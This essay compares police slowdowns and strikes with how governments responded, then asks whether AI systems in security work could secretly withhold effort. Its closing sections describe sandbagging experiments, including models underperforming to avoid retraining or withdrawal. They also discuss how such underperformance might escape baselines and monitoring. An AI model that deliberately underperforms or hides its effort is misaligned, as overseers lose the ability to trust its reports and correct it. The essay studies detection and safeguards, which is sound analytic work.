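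### San Francisco's recalled prosecutor

Elected prosecutors can also become targets. Chesa Boudin won office as San Francisco's district attorney in November 2019, promising to reduce imprisonment and hold police more accountable. The police union had paid for advertisements calling him "the #1 choice of criminals and gang members". By early 2022 his office was prosecuting six officers, and the police chief was trying to leave an agreement that let Boudin's staff lead investigations into police shootings. On June 7, 2022, voters removed him by 55% to 45%.

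Yogev, Anna Kyriazis and Lauren Schechter compared the ten weeks before that vote with the ten weeks after it. Stops, crime reports and arrests by San Francisco's police fell until the recall and then began to rise, as did the number of people in jail. Emergency calls and crime reports that residents filed online did not change in the same way, so a sudden change in crime is an unlikely explanation. Short staffing is also unlikely, since a police force does not gain many officers that quickly.

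Officers might simply have stopped making arrests that they expected Boudin's office to drop, which would be a reasonable use of their time and need no political motive. Some evidence fits this explanation. Capital & Main, a Californian news site, describes a newspaper's analysis showing that Boudin charged a smaller share of lower-level offences than before. But the same analysis found that he charged a larger share of rape and drug cases. Prosecutors had not become reluctant to pursue serious crime in general, yet felony arrests rose after the recall.

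The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Boudin stayed in office for a month after losing, and the mayor did not name his successor, Brooke Jenkins, until July 7. Police activity began to recover while Boudin's staff were still deciding which cases to charge. Yogev found that prosecutors changed their behaviour after the recall only by dismissing more cases, which should have discouraged officers from making arrests. Still, more than half of the ten weeks after the vote came after Jenkins's appointment, and some of the later rise may reflect officers' confidence in her.

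Low morale fits better. The police chief admitted during the campaign to "serious morale issues", which he blamed partly on the conflict with Boudin, and officers who disliked Boudin would have cheered up when he lost. It is less clear why morale would have kept falling in the last ten weeks before the vote, when the conflict was already more than two years old. Officers who wanted voters to feel unsafe would have had the most reason to do less in those weeks. This favours deliberate pressure, but ten weeks is a short time to judge a trend, and Yogev thinks any change probably spread by word of mouth rather than by order.

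The result is also weak evidence about the rest of Boudin's time in office. San Francisco's police made fewer arrests in 2020, his first year, than in any earlier year on record, and early estimates for 2021 were lower still, according to Capital & Main. The pandemic, which began two months after he took office, is an obvious alternative cause. Anyone who compares arrests before and after a reform prosecutor's election can easily blame the prosecutor, or the police, for a change that would have happened anyway.

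Evidence from other places is mixed. Police in Portland, Oregon, shifted blame as they did in San Francisco, and their chief publicly told them to stop telling residents that the district attorney would not prosecute crimes. Yogev also cites research suggesting that police change how often they use deadly force after an incumbent prosecutor loses, perhaps to protect themselves because they don't know how the new prosecutor will treat them. Some of the studies that Wirsching reviews found that police pulled back after protests or federal investigations, while others found little or no change.

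Officers' politics do not seem to affect enforcement much in ordinary times. *Political Diversity in US Police Agencies* (2025) found that Republican and Democratic officers often enforce the law similarly. In Chicago, white Democrats made more arrests for violent crime than white Republicans. If police do punish politicians, a shared grievance is therefore a more likely cause than party loyalty.

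### Anger or strategy

The evidence that police do less when they feel wronged is strong, mainly because which New Jersey police lost in arbitration was close to random. Police in New York probably did target particular politicians this way in 2020, but the effect was modest and the estimate depends on a debatable comparison with ambulances. The timing in San Francisco is suggestive of the same behavior. The evidence that unions planned any of it is weak.

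Wirsching argues that the officers' motive makes little difference to the politician, because voters blame politicians for bad service even if the officers only wanted revenge. The motive does make little difference to the damage, but it affects how the damage can end. Officers who are applying pressure should go back to work once they get what they want, but officers who are merely angry may not. In New Jersey, nobody could have offered the officers anything, because the award was final.

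New York could still provide a better test. Term limits forced most of the council members who backed the cut out of office at the end of 2021. If police were punishing those members personally, the extra delay in their districts should have disappeared once their successors arrived, particularly where the new member was friendlier to the police. If the delay persisted, it was more likely caused by something about the districts themselves. Wirsching's data end in June 2021, six months before the members left, so this test would need later data.

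## When governments gave in and when they did not

A government under pressure from its police has to decide whether to concede or wait. Police in Baltimore, San Francisco and New Orleans went on strike in the 1970s and defied court orders to stop. San Francisco's officers won a 13% raise in less than three days. Baltimore's officers got a better pay scale a year later, but their union lost its right to bargain. New Orleans police won a strike in February 1979, then lost a second one.

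### San Francisco, 1975

San Francisco traditionally paid its police as much as the best-paid force in California. In 1975 that was the Los Angeles force, and matching it would have taken a raise of about 13%. Brooks (1980) explains in *Politics of Crime in the 1970's* that the timing was bad, because property owners had just received higher tax assessments and eight of the city's eleven supervisors were running for office in November. On August 18 the supervisors offered 6.5%, and about 90% of the police walked out. Most of the firefighters joined them two days later.

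There was some looting and vandalism. Time reported that four armed youths went from table to table in a Chinatown restaurant, robbing about 70 diners, but it found no general crime wave. The supervisors asked the governor for 200 highway patrol officers, but Mayor Joseph Alioto would not sign the request because he feared it would wreck the negotiations.

Alioto had threatened to fire the strikers, but before dawn on August 21 he gave them the full raise, starting on October 15. Brooks reports that Alioto's deal would cost $9.6 million in the first year, compared with $6.9 million for the supervisors' offer and $13.6 million for the strikers' demand. The delay saved money only in that first year, because the city would pay the full rate from October onwards. When the supervisors unanimously rejected the deal, Alioto declared an emergency and imposed it anyway. He also granted an amnesty.

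The strikers won because Alioto, who had the power to settle with them, had the least to lose by doing so. He owed much of his career to organised labour, and voters could not punish him for conceding because he was months from the end of his last term, while the supervisors would face voters in eleven weeks.

### San Francisco's voters respond

The supervisors put several changes to the city's charter on the November ballot. Voters decided by 135,472 to 55,332 that police and firefighters who went on strike should automatically lose their jobs. By 128,079 to 63,523, they also replaced the link to California's best-paid force with a link to average pay in cities of more than 100,000 people. The next morning officers began ticketing illegally parked cars in large numbers, which Brooks calls "an overwhelming public relations blunder".

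A year earlier, the same voters had strongly supported better retirement benefits for police and firefighters. The strike helped change their minds, but so did the higher tax assessments that had arrived in between. Voters had also nearly approved a general limit on city workers' pay in 1974. But a rule that strikers must lose their jobs was clearly a response to the strike.

The new formula may have cost officers more than the strike gained them. Alioto's deal raised an officer's pay to $18,816, $1,092 more than the supervisors had offered. If the average city paid 6% less than the best-paid force, an officer on that salary would lose about $1,130 a year under the new formula. The formula did result from the strike and last until 1993, as the San Francisco Police Officers Association, the officers' union, says, but the supervisors had proposed it to hold police pay down.

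Other city employees suffered too. The supervisors' ballot campaign that autumn laid the foundation for a strike by municipal workers the next year, according to FoundSF's *City Workers Strike of 1976*.

### Baltimore, 1974

Baltimore's police began protesting in July 1974, after rejecting the city's pay offer. They wrote huge numbers of traffic tickets, including two for the mayor's limousine, and filed detailed reports on found property such as pennies and abandoned bathtubs. In *Hoyt v. Police Commissioner*, Judge Singley (1977) found that the police commissioner, Donald Pomerleau, had apparently given these protests tacit approval because he wanted the city to resume negotiations. His department released members of the union's steering committee from duty to attend its meetings.

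On July 11 the committee called a strike without Pomerleau's approval. The strike involved 901 officers, 36% of the city's patrolmen. The court counted 276 burglaries of businesses and 52 lootings between eight that evening and midnight the next day. Emergency operators took about 533 calls an hour, and another 953 calls could not get through. The governor sent 115 state troopers on July 12, and that night was quiet. There were far too few troopers to replace the strikers, but most patrolmen were still working, and a convoy of 100 police cars was highly visible.

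The officers' pay ranged from $8,761 to $11,082. They had asked for $12,500 to $14,500, and the city had offered a 5.5% raise. When the strike ended on July 16, they got no immediate raise, but the city promised a scale of $10,000 to $13,500 from July 1975 and kept its promise. The new scale was 8% to 15% higher than the offer they had refused, although it came a year later and inflation was high.

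As in Boston in 1919, separate authorities controlled pay and discipline in Baltimore. The city could improve its pay offer, but only Pomerleau could grant the strikers an amnesty, and he refused. He had recognised the union in 1973 on the condition that it would not support strikes, slowdowns or "blue flu epidemics". The day after the strike he withdrew that recognition and stopped deducting union dues from officers' pay. Baltimore's police did not regain the right to bargain until 1982. A judge also fined the union $25,000 and its executive director $10,000.

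Pomerleau could not easily have replaced 901 officers, so he punished some much more severely than others. A special unit opened a file on every striker and separated union officials and the first officers to leave their posts from those who followed. It also singled out anyone who had coerced or threatened colleagues. The department tried to remove 170 officers and only reprimanded many others. The 55 dismissed officers who brought the case before Judge Singley complained that others had done much the same and kept their jobs. Singley answered that even defendants in the same criminal case need not receive identical sentences.

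This was more practical than Boston's mass dismissal or San Francisco's amnesty because it kept most of the force at work and still made leading a strike dangerous. However, it did less to deter followers, whom a strike also needs.

### New Orleans: thirty hours, then sixteen days

Ernest Morial, the first Black mayor of New Orleans, inherited a $40 million budget shortfall when he took office in 1978. He raised police pay but paid for this partly by cutting sick leave and holidays for city employees, including the police. Officers in the Police Association of New Orleans, a Teamsters-affiliated union, struck on February 8, 1979, less than three weeks before Mardi Gras. After 30 hours Morial recognised their union, restored the lost leave and granted an amnesty, according to 64 Parishes' *Mardi Gras Canceled* (2018).

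The union immediately asked for more and gave the city less than a week to agree. It wanted to include higher-ranking officers in its bargaining unit. It also wanted compulsory binding arbitration, which Morial strongly opposed, as WWL-TV's *40 years ago* recounts. The officers thought the city could not afford to lose the Carnival season, which was worth about $250 million to local businesses, and one said the police held "four aces".

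Morial had no obvious replacement for the police. He asked for the National Guard, but Governor Edwin Edwards urged him to cancel the parades if police walked out, because managing Carnival crowds required experienced police. Morial offered limited arbitration on money and a cooling-off period until March 5, but the officers went on strike again. Mardi Gras fell on February 27, so if they had accepted, they would have lost their strongest leverage before the talks were over.

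The captains of the krewes, the private clubs that stage the parades, then announced that they would not let the police hold Carnival hostage, and warned that "the same procedure can be used each year" if the tactic worked. Sixteen krewes cancelled their parades, and thirteen others moved theirs out of the city. This solved Morial's problem, because the city could not replace its police but needed fewer of them without the parades. National Guard troops helped patrol on Mardi Gras, when residents still put on costumes and celebrated in the streets.

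The officers could use the parades as leverage only until the krewes cancelled them. Continuing the strike after that gave the krewes no reason to regret their decision. The officers returned to work on March 3 without an agreement.

The public blamed the strikers. The *Times-Picayune* blamed them in a front-page editorial, and one resident told reporters that he had sympathised with the police until they asked for too much. *Year Without Mardi Gras* (Bovenkerk, 1993) argues that people also feared the Teamsters would bring organised crime into city government. *Holding Mardi Gras Hostage* (Chadwick, 2013) stresses an unlikely alliance between Morial and the city's white social elite, which ran several of the most prestigious krewes and was losing its political power. Morial won a second term.

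The courts probably mattered less. Louisiana had no statute against police strikes, so the Louisiana Court of Appeal had to decide in *City of New Orleans v. Police Ass'n of La* (1979) whether they were legal. On March 1, more than a week after the parades were called off, it held that police strikes were illegal, citing the disorder in Boston and Montreal. But the judges also noted that the order before them could prohibit the strike without forcing any individual officer to return to work.

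Bovenkerk concludes that the defeat weakened the union for many years. In July 1988 more than 300 New Orleans officers apparently called in sick together because their pay was low and they still had no contract. Sixty state troopers filled in, bringing the number of officers and troopers on patrol to 143, compared with the usual 83, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The police chief said the streets were probably safer than usual. The union probably did not want residents to hear that, but the city could not have borrowed so many troopers indefinitely.

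### Armed police in London and prison officers in New York

British police cannot legally strike, but carrying a gun is voluntary. In September 2023 prosecutors charged a firearms officer in London's Metropolitan Police with murdering Chris Kaba, an unarmed Black man he had shot a year earlier. More than 100 of the officer's colleagues handed in their firearms permits and stopped doing armed work. Because the duty was voluntary, they could refuse it openly without facing the usual penalties. The force borrowed armed officers from its neighbours and asked the army to stand by in case of a terrorist attack. Within days enough of its own officers had returned to armed work that it no longer needed the soldiers.

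The home secretary, Suella Braverman, quickly ordered a review of how the law treats armed police. She could not withdraw the murder charge, because that decision belonged to independent prosecutors. A jury acquitted the officer, Martyn Blake, in October 2024. Two days later the government, by then run by a different party, announced plans to keep firearms officers charged over shootings anonymous unless they were convicted. The protest may have contributed to the change, but the threats Blake had faced after a judge allowed his name to be published gave ministers a separate reason to act.

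The Taylor Law covers New York's prison officers as well as its police. On February 17, 2025, officers at two state prisons walked out without their union's approval, and the strike soon spread to nearly all of the state's 42 prisons. They objected to long stretches of forced overtime and to the HALT law, which limits solitary confinement. Governor Kathy Hochul sent in thousands of National Guard troops. The strike ended on March 10, after the state agreed to suspend parts of HALT for 90 days and to change overtime and scheduling. By then the state had dismissed about 2,000 officers who had not come back in time.

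The officers won a temporary suspension of HALT, but the dismissals were meant to be permanent. The dismissals also hurt the state badly, because its prisons were already short of staff and needed the Guard for months afterwards. Prisoners suffered most from the strike itself, losing visits and spending much longer locked in their cells. New Yorkers in prison for serious crimes cannot vote, so a governor can more easily hold out against a strike that mainly hurts them.

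### What the outcomes had in common

| Dispute | Who covered for the missing officers | What officers got at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 1974 | State troopers and the officers still at work | A promise of higher pay in 1975, but no amnesty | Dismissals, and no bargaining until 1982 |
| San Francisco, 1975 | The mayor declined outside police | A 13% raise and an amnesty | A less generous pay formula, and dismissal for future strikers |
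| New Orleans, first strike, 1979 | Barely tested in 30 hours | Union recognition, restored leave and an amnesty | A second strike within days |
| New Orleans, second strike, 1979 | National Guard, after the krewes cancelled | Nothing | A weakened union |
| London, 2023 | Other forces, with soldiers on standby | A review, while the murder charge stood | A promise of anonymity for officers facing trial |
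| New York prisons, 2025 | National Guard | Temporary changes to prison rules and overtime | About 2,000 dismissals |

Governments that brought in replacements conceded less, but the replacements may not be why, because a mayor who intends to settle has little reason to call for troops. Alioto, for example, could have had highway patrol officers but chose not to bring them in. The second New Orleans strike is better evidence, because Morial wanted to resist from the start but was in serious trouble until the krewes reduced the need for policing.

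Public anger at the police did not prevent an expensive settlement in San Francisco, since Alioto did not have to face the voters again. But within three months the supervisors were able to use that anger to bring in a new pay formula. Officers who win by frightening a city may therefore want their gains secured in a form that voters cannot easily undo.

The penalties the law allowed do little to explain which governments gave in. All the American strikes in the table were illegal or defied court orders, but Alioto and Morial gave amnesties while Pomerleau and Hochul dismissed strikers. San Francisco could hardly have fired about 1,700 officers, but Pomerleau could single out the leaders, and Hochul already had soldiers doing the strikers' work.

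Demands for money were the easiest to meet, because the two sides could compromise on a figure or a starting date. Binding arbitration in New Orleans would have required the city to give up some control of its police permanently. The London officers were protesting against a prosecution that no minister could stop. Police with demands like these can still put pressure on a government, but an official who cannot or will not grant them has to end the dispute another way.

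Six disputes are too few to say which of these conditions matters most, especially since several usually occurred together. They are also among the best-known disputes, and a list like this leaves out cities that quietly raise police pay to prevent a strike.

### Do bargaining laws prevent strikes?

None of the three cities that had strikes in the 1970s was in a state with compulsory arbitration for police at the time. Ichniowski investigated whether such laws make a difference, using records of 81 police strikes in 1972, 1973 and 1976 to 1978. The study covers 874 cities and towns, with 2,998 observations, each for one city or town in one year. It divides state laws into four groups.

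| State law on police bargaining | Strikes | Share of city-years with a strike | Estimated yearly chance for an average city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, or bargaining illegal | 49 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| City may bargain but need not | 7 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| City must bargain, no compulsory arbitration | 20 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| City must bargain, with compulsory arbitration | 5 | 0.6% | 0.25% |

The last column adjusts for police pay, population, state union strength and other differences. An average city in a state with arbitration was about one-eleventh as likely to have a strike as one in a state that required bargaining but provided no arbitration. Towns with fewer than 10,000 people entered the data only if their police had struck, which makes the unadjusted shares too high. Leaving those towns out hardly changed the results.

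Ichniowski concludes that strikes were rarer wherever the law provided for bargaining. The evidence is weak for states that required bargaining without arbitration. Their unadjusted strike rate was slightly higher than that of states with no law, and the adjusted difference over the whole period was small enough to be due to chance. The right to negotiate may do little to prevent strikes if neither side has a way to end a deadlock.

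### Cities whose law changed

States that pass bargaining laws may already have had calmer police forces. To check this, Ichniowski followed the same cities before and after their state changed its law.

In cities whose states later passed a bargaining law, police did not strike in any of the 53 city-years before the change. In states that never passed one, police struck in 5.2% of city-years. At that rate, there would have been about a 6% chance of seeing no strikes in 53 city-years. The states that passed laws were therefore probably more peaceful to begin with, which explains part of the apparent benefit of bargaining. In the 65 cities that went from no law to compulsory bargaining without arbitration, police struck nine times after the change, or in 4.9% of city-years. A duty to bargain might have caused strikes by raising officers' expectations, although nine strikes are not many.

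The benefit of arbitration also showed up in the same test. In 89 cities whose state already required bargaining and then added arbitration, the share of city-years with a strike fell from 8.4% to 0.5%, with seven strikes before the change and one after. These numbers are small too, but the drop is large and matches the comparison between states, so arbitration very likely did prevent strikes.

Ichniowski also interviewed people on both sides of all five strikes that happened despite arbitration. In four of them, the most common complaint was that the process had taken too long after the old contract expired. One city had had seven city managers in seven years. Its police also thought management was in no hurry, because state law capped the interest on back pay at 3%. In another city, management would not let officers use arbitration at all.

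Police in states without bargaining laws were more likely to say they had no other way to break a deadlock, or that they wanted their first written contract. One mayor repeatedly tore up tentative agreements in front of the union's representative. Binding arbitration would have helped there because the mayor could not have rejected the award.

The drawback of this protection is that an arbitrator can order a raise that voters never approved and that the city struggles to afford. In 1980 Massachusetts voters repealed compulsory arbitration for police and firefighters in the same referendum that capped local taxes. Ichniowski did not measure whether fewer strikes came at the cost of higher pay.

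### Does arbitration turn strikes into slowdowns?

Arbitration might simply push police into quieter forms of protest. Ichniowski used federal records of work stoppages, which would not include officers who came to work but wrote fewer tickets. A state with no recorded strikes could therefore still have a serious problem with slowdowns.

Some later disputes fit the suspicion that arbitration moved protests into slowdowns. New Jersey's police solved fewer crimes after losing in arbitration. The 1997 slowdown in New York and the 2004 sickout in Atlantic City both happened during contract disputes in places that had arbitration. But police also slowed down before arbitration was common, as Detroit's did in 1967. To show that arbitration caused the shift, researchers would have to count slowdowns before and after the laws changed, which is very difficult because slowdowns are easy to deny.

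A simpler explanation is that arbitration cannot resolve many grievances. An arbitrator can set a salary but cannot drop a criminal charge, make a mayor apologise or repeal a law on solitary confinement. The police who slowed down work in New York in 2014–15 and those who called in sick in Atlanta in 2020 were angry about such matters. New York's officers were also still waiting for a pay award years after their contract expired, and Ichniowski's interviews suggest that such a long delay makes arbitration much less valuable.

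If arbitration turned some strikes into slowdowns, residents would probably still gain, because slowdowns hurt them less than strikes do. City officials might like the change less, since they would face more protests that they could not prove were happening.

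## Could AI security forces withhold effort in the same way?

Suppose an army uses an AI system to search drone footage for weapons. In the month after a change of policy, the share of weapons it finds falls from 90% to 75%. The enemy may have improved its camouflage, or the weather may have been bad. Or perhaps the system can recognise the missing weapons but is not reporting them. Commanders would have to guess the cause, as in New York's slowdown of 2014–15. An AI system that planned police patrols or directed troops could withhold effort in the same way, and its poor decisions would look like errors or the result of a hard task.

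There is no documented case of an AI system deliberately holding back in deployed security work, for any reason. AI systems do such work, though. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in 2024. 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the military used it to sort and analyse intelligence inside Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because much of this work is secret and a successful slowdown would look like a run of mistakes.

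### Evidence that models sometimes underperform on purpose

An AI system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability, whether or not it has feelings about the task. In practice, researchers look for models that answer well under ordinary conditions and worse when good answers would have unwelcome consequences.

Most of this research is about the tests that developers run before releasing a model. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might do badly on these tests on purpose, because showing dangerous skill in biology or cyberattacks may lead to extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal.

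*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with older attempts to teach apes language, describes two typical experiments on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In the study that coined the term, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. It did so, though it readily answered correctly under other instructions. In another study, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics, but its instructions also said it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It then scored worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

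*Propensities Please* (2026) used a more elaborate story, in which a model played a data-analysis assistant whose goal was to help as many users as possible. Its instructions said that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would lead to retraining that ended this work, so it should secretly underperform on such tests. The study treats sandbagging in this setting as a sign of what a model might do, not as proof that any existing model was doing it.

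In all three experiments the researchers supplied the reason for underperforming, and in two they also ordered it. A model that follows such an order is not protesting, just as a police officer is not protesting when a sergeant tells him to stop writing tickets. The experiments therefore show that models can hold back selectively, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) does cite research in which some models schemed spontaneously, including by underperforming.

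Whether an AI withholds effort also depends on the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models given coding tasks wrote correct code even after stating in their reasoning that they meant to underperform. Much security work, such as judging an intelligence report, produces no output that a computer can check as easily.

Developers describe their own tests in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports finding no new concerning alignment properties. The company rated its more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, gives that model the same rating but puts its risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet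 models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the alignment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed similar to that of previous models.

These ratings are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). The report's summary warns that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2026).

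A model that deliberately underperforms on a test gains only if nobody notices. The behavior seen in laboratory tests is therefore closer to ordinary shirking than to a police protest, which officers want the mayor to notice.

### Motive and coordination

AI systems earn no wages, so the most common cause of police protests does not apply to them. But training could give them other aims. Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. A model with such values might do poor work on surveillance that conflicted with them. If its only aim was to make the surveillance fail, it would not need to make demands, so it would avoid the main difficulty police unions face in a hidden protest.

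Using a slowdown as leverage would be more complicated, because the model would have to aim at changing an official's decision and predict that bad service would help. An experiment in which a model avoids retraining is weak evidence of such behavior. Voters who cannot tell who caused bad service might punish a politician for an AI system's failures even if the system had no such aim.

Coordination would be much easier for AI systems than for police. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so a thousand copies in the same situation will tend to respond alike without a union, meeting or memo. The union president's warnings and newsletter helped to prove that the Nassau County bus drivers were on strike. Copies of a model might leave no similar evidence, and no leader could call them back to work.

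The copies' similarity also makes the simplest statistical test for a protest unreliable. Mass sick calls are strong evidence of a police protest because officers mostly fall ill independently. Copies of a model share weaknesses, so a new kind of camouflage that defeats one copy will probably defeat all of them on the same day. A sudden drop in performance across a whole AI force could therefore easily have an innocent cause.

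But if a thousand copies share a fault, engineers can look for it in any one of them, so the authority does not have to work out which copies took part. Atlantic City, by contrast, knew that its officers had coordinated a sickout but could not show which of them were well.

### Is there a reliable baseline?

Tonawanda could accuse its police of a slowdown because it knew how many tickets they had written in earlier years. A buyer of an AI system can similarly measure its performance before putting it to work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures sandbagging by comparing a model's baseline results with its results when it has a reason to underperform.

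Comparing a model's performance with a baseline fails if the baseline is too low. Suppose a model can find 95% of the weapons in a set of footage but finds only 80% when the army first tests it. If it keeps finding 80% in service, the records will show no decline. *Propensities Please* identifies this as a general difficulty, since sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, which may be unknown. Police can hide a slowdown this way too, but if a force has always done little, a mayor can't tell from its output when it is angry.

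Tests can also be too easy, so a model with a nearly perfect score might be far more capable than the test can show. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as saying that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the company's process for judging such risks was breaking down.

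New models also arrive so often that nobody has years of records for any one of them. When a new model does worse than the old one on some task, the difference may simply come from its training.

Psychologists can catch some people who fake poor memory, even without knowing how good their memory really is. On 100 questions with two possible answers each, someone who knows nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. A guesser will score 30 or lower only about once in 25,000 attempts, so someone who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models told to underperform, but the models did not avoid the correct answers in this way. The method also could not catch a modest slowdown, because a system that finds 75% of weapons instead of 90% is still doing much better than chance. The study calls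 detection methods underdeveloped. Britain's AI Security Institute compared ten of them in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025).

### Running the same task again

An authority has a great advantage with an AI system because it can repeat the task. An army that keeps the drone footage and a copy of the model can run the model on the same footage as often as it likes, whereas a police department can't recreate a past patrol to see whether an officer would stop the same driver.

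It can also change one detail at a time. Suppose the model finds the weapon in 90 of 100 clips when the instructions describe a training exercise, but in only 60 of the same clips when they describe an operation that might conflict with its values. Chance differences between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 clips, so a gap of 30 is far too large to be luck. Since only the description changed, it must have caused the gap. New York's mayor had no comparable test in 2014, when several possible causes of the slowdown arose within a few weeks.

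Even this would not fully prove intent. The description of a real operation might change which weapons the model looks for, or make it more cautious about raising false alarms. A model that recognises the rerun as a test may also behave differently than it did in the field. Many tasks are also harder to repeat than a search of old footage. If a system directs a patrol, its choices change what happens next, and no record shows what the patrol would have met on another route.

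A model's written reasoning can help fill the gap. In several of the experiments, models stated that they meant to underperform, and *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* suggests that this kind of strategic reasoning may be more likely than ordinary mistakes to appear in what a model writes. An investigator may therefore sometimes find an explicit admission, which police unions have learned not to provide, though finding no admission proves much less than finding one.

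### Punishment and replacement

Deniability protects police mainly because they are entitled to a hearing at which somebody has to prove misconduct. A government can't dock an AI system's pay, but it can stop using the system because its results are poor, without showing why they are poor. Deniability therefore protects an AI system much less once people have noticed the problem. It still helps if they blame the poor results on the difficulty of the task and keep using the system.

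Threats could also backfire. In several of the experiments, the prospect of retraining or withdrawal after a high score gave the model its reason to underperform. A developer who must retrain models with dangerous abilities cannot easily remove that reason.

Replacing a model ought to be faster than replacing Boston's police, which took more than three months, because a new model needs no recruits or uniforms and can start work everywhere at once. But a government that withdraws a model loses every copy of it, whereas Baltimore's police commissioner could dismiss the leaders of a strike and keep most of their followers. If all the available models come from similar training, the replacement may have the same fault.

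Practical dependence can also slow the change. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September it was still preparing to move its classified work off them, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It stopped using Claude only around the start of October, about seven months after the order, because so many systems contained it. OpenAI, Google and xAI had been willing to supply replacements. During a war, seven months might be far too long.

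### Open refusal and secret withholding

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", defined as giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. Claude may keep its reasons for refusing to itself, but it should be open about the refusal, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The document also lists not secretly withholding full effort among the behaviors of a safe model.

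Anthropic's rules permit open refusal but forbid secretly withholding effort. New York's Taylor Law bans both, which gives officers good reason to choose hidden slowdowns because they are harder to prove. When London's armed police refused openly in 2023, their commanders knew which work needed covering. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi thinks openness about holding back is a good rule for people too.

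Such a rule is useful only if training makes the model follow it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Open refusal also has a drawback in security work. A police force can borrow officers after a refusal, but a commander in the middle of an operation may have no time to find another system.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

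The Pentagon raised this worry about Anthropic in 2026, although it blamed the company more than the model. Anthropic's contract terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

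On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal designation letter covered only the use of Claude in military contracts and did not affect most customers. Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

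Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's fears in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The model might also "drift" and get worse as the company introduced new data, or it might contain hidden biases. An AI force might secretly do less in similar ways, but the memo attributed these risks to a hostile company.

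Two courts reached opposite conclusions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no evidence that the company could interfere with a model once the military had installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can alter it only by supplying an entirely new one, which the Pentagon and its contractors test against known baselines before using. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that, and that only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for its views.

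Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic by law to supply Claude, which implied that the model was essential. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation. Lin found that this disagreement amounted to a question from one Anthropic executive, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection. Katsas thought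 the Pentagon could still reasonably fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the majority's view that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". New York's highest court, by contrast, judged the Nassau bus drivers by their motive. Ignoring motive makes it much easier for a government to act against deniable conduct, but it also exposes people who have been open about their terms to the same action.

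Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply have declined to buy Claude. Supporting the government, Thayer wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot plan confidently if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

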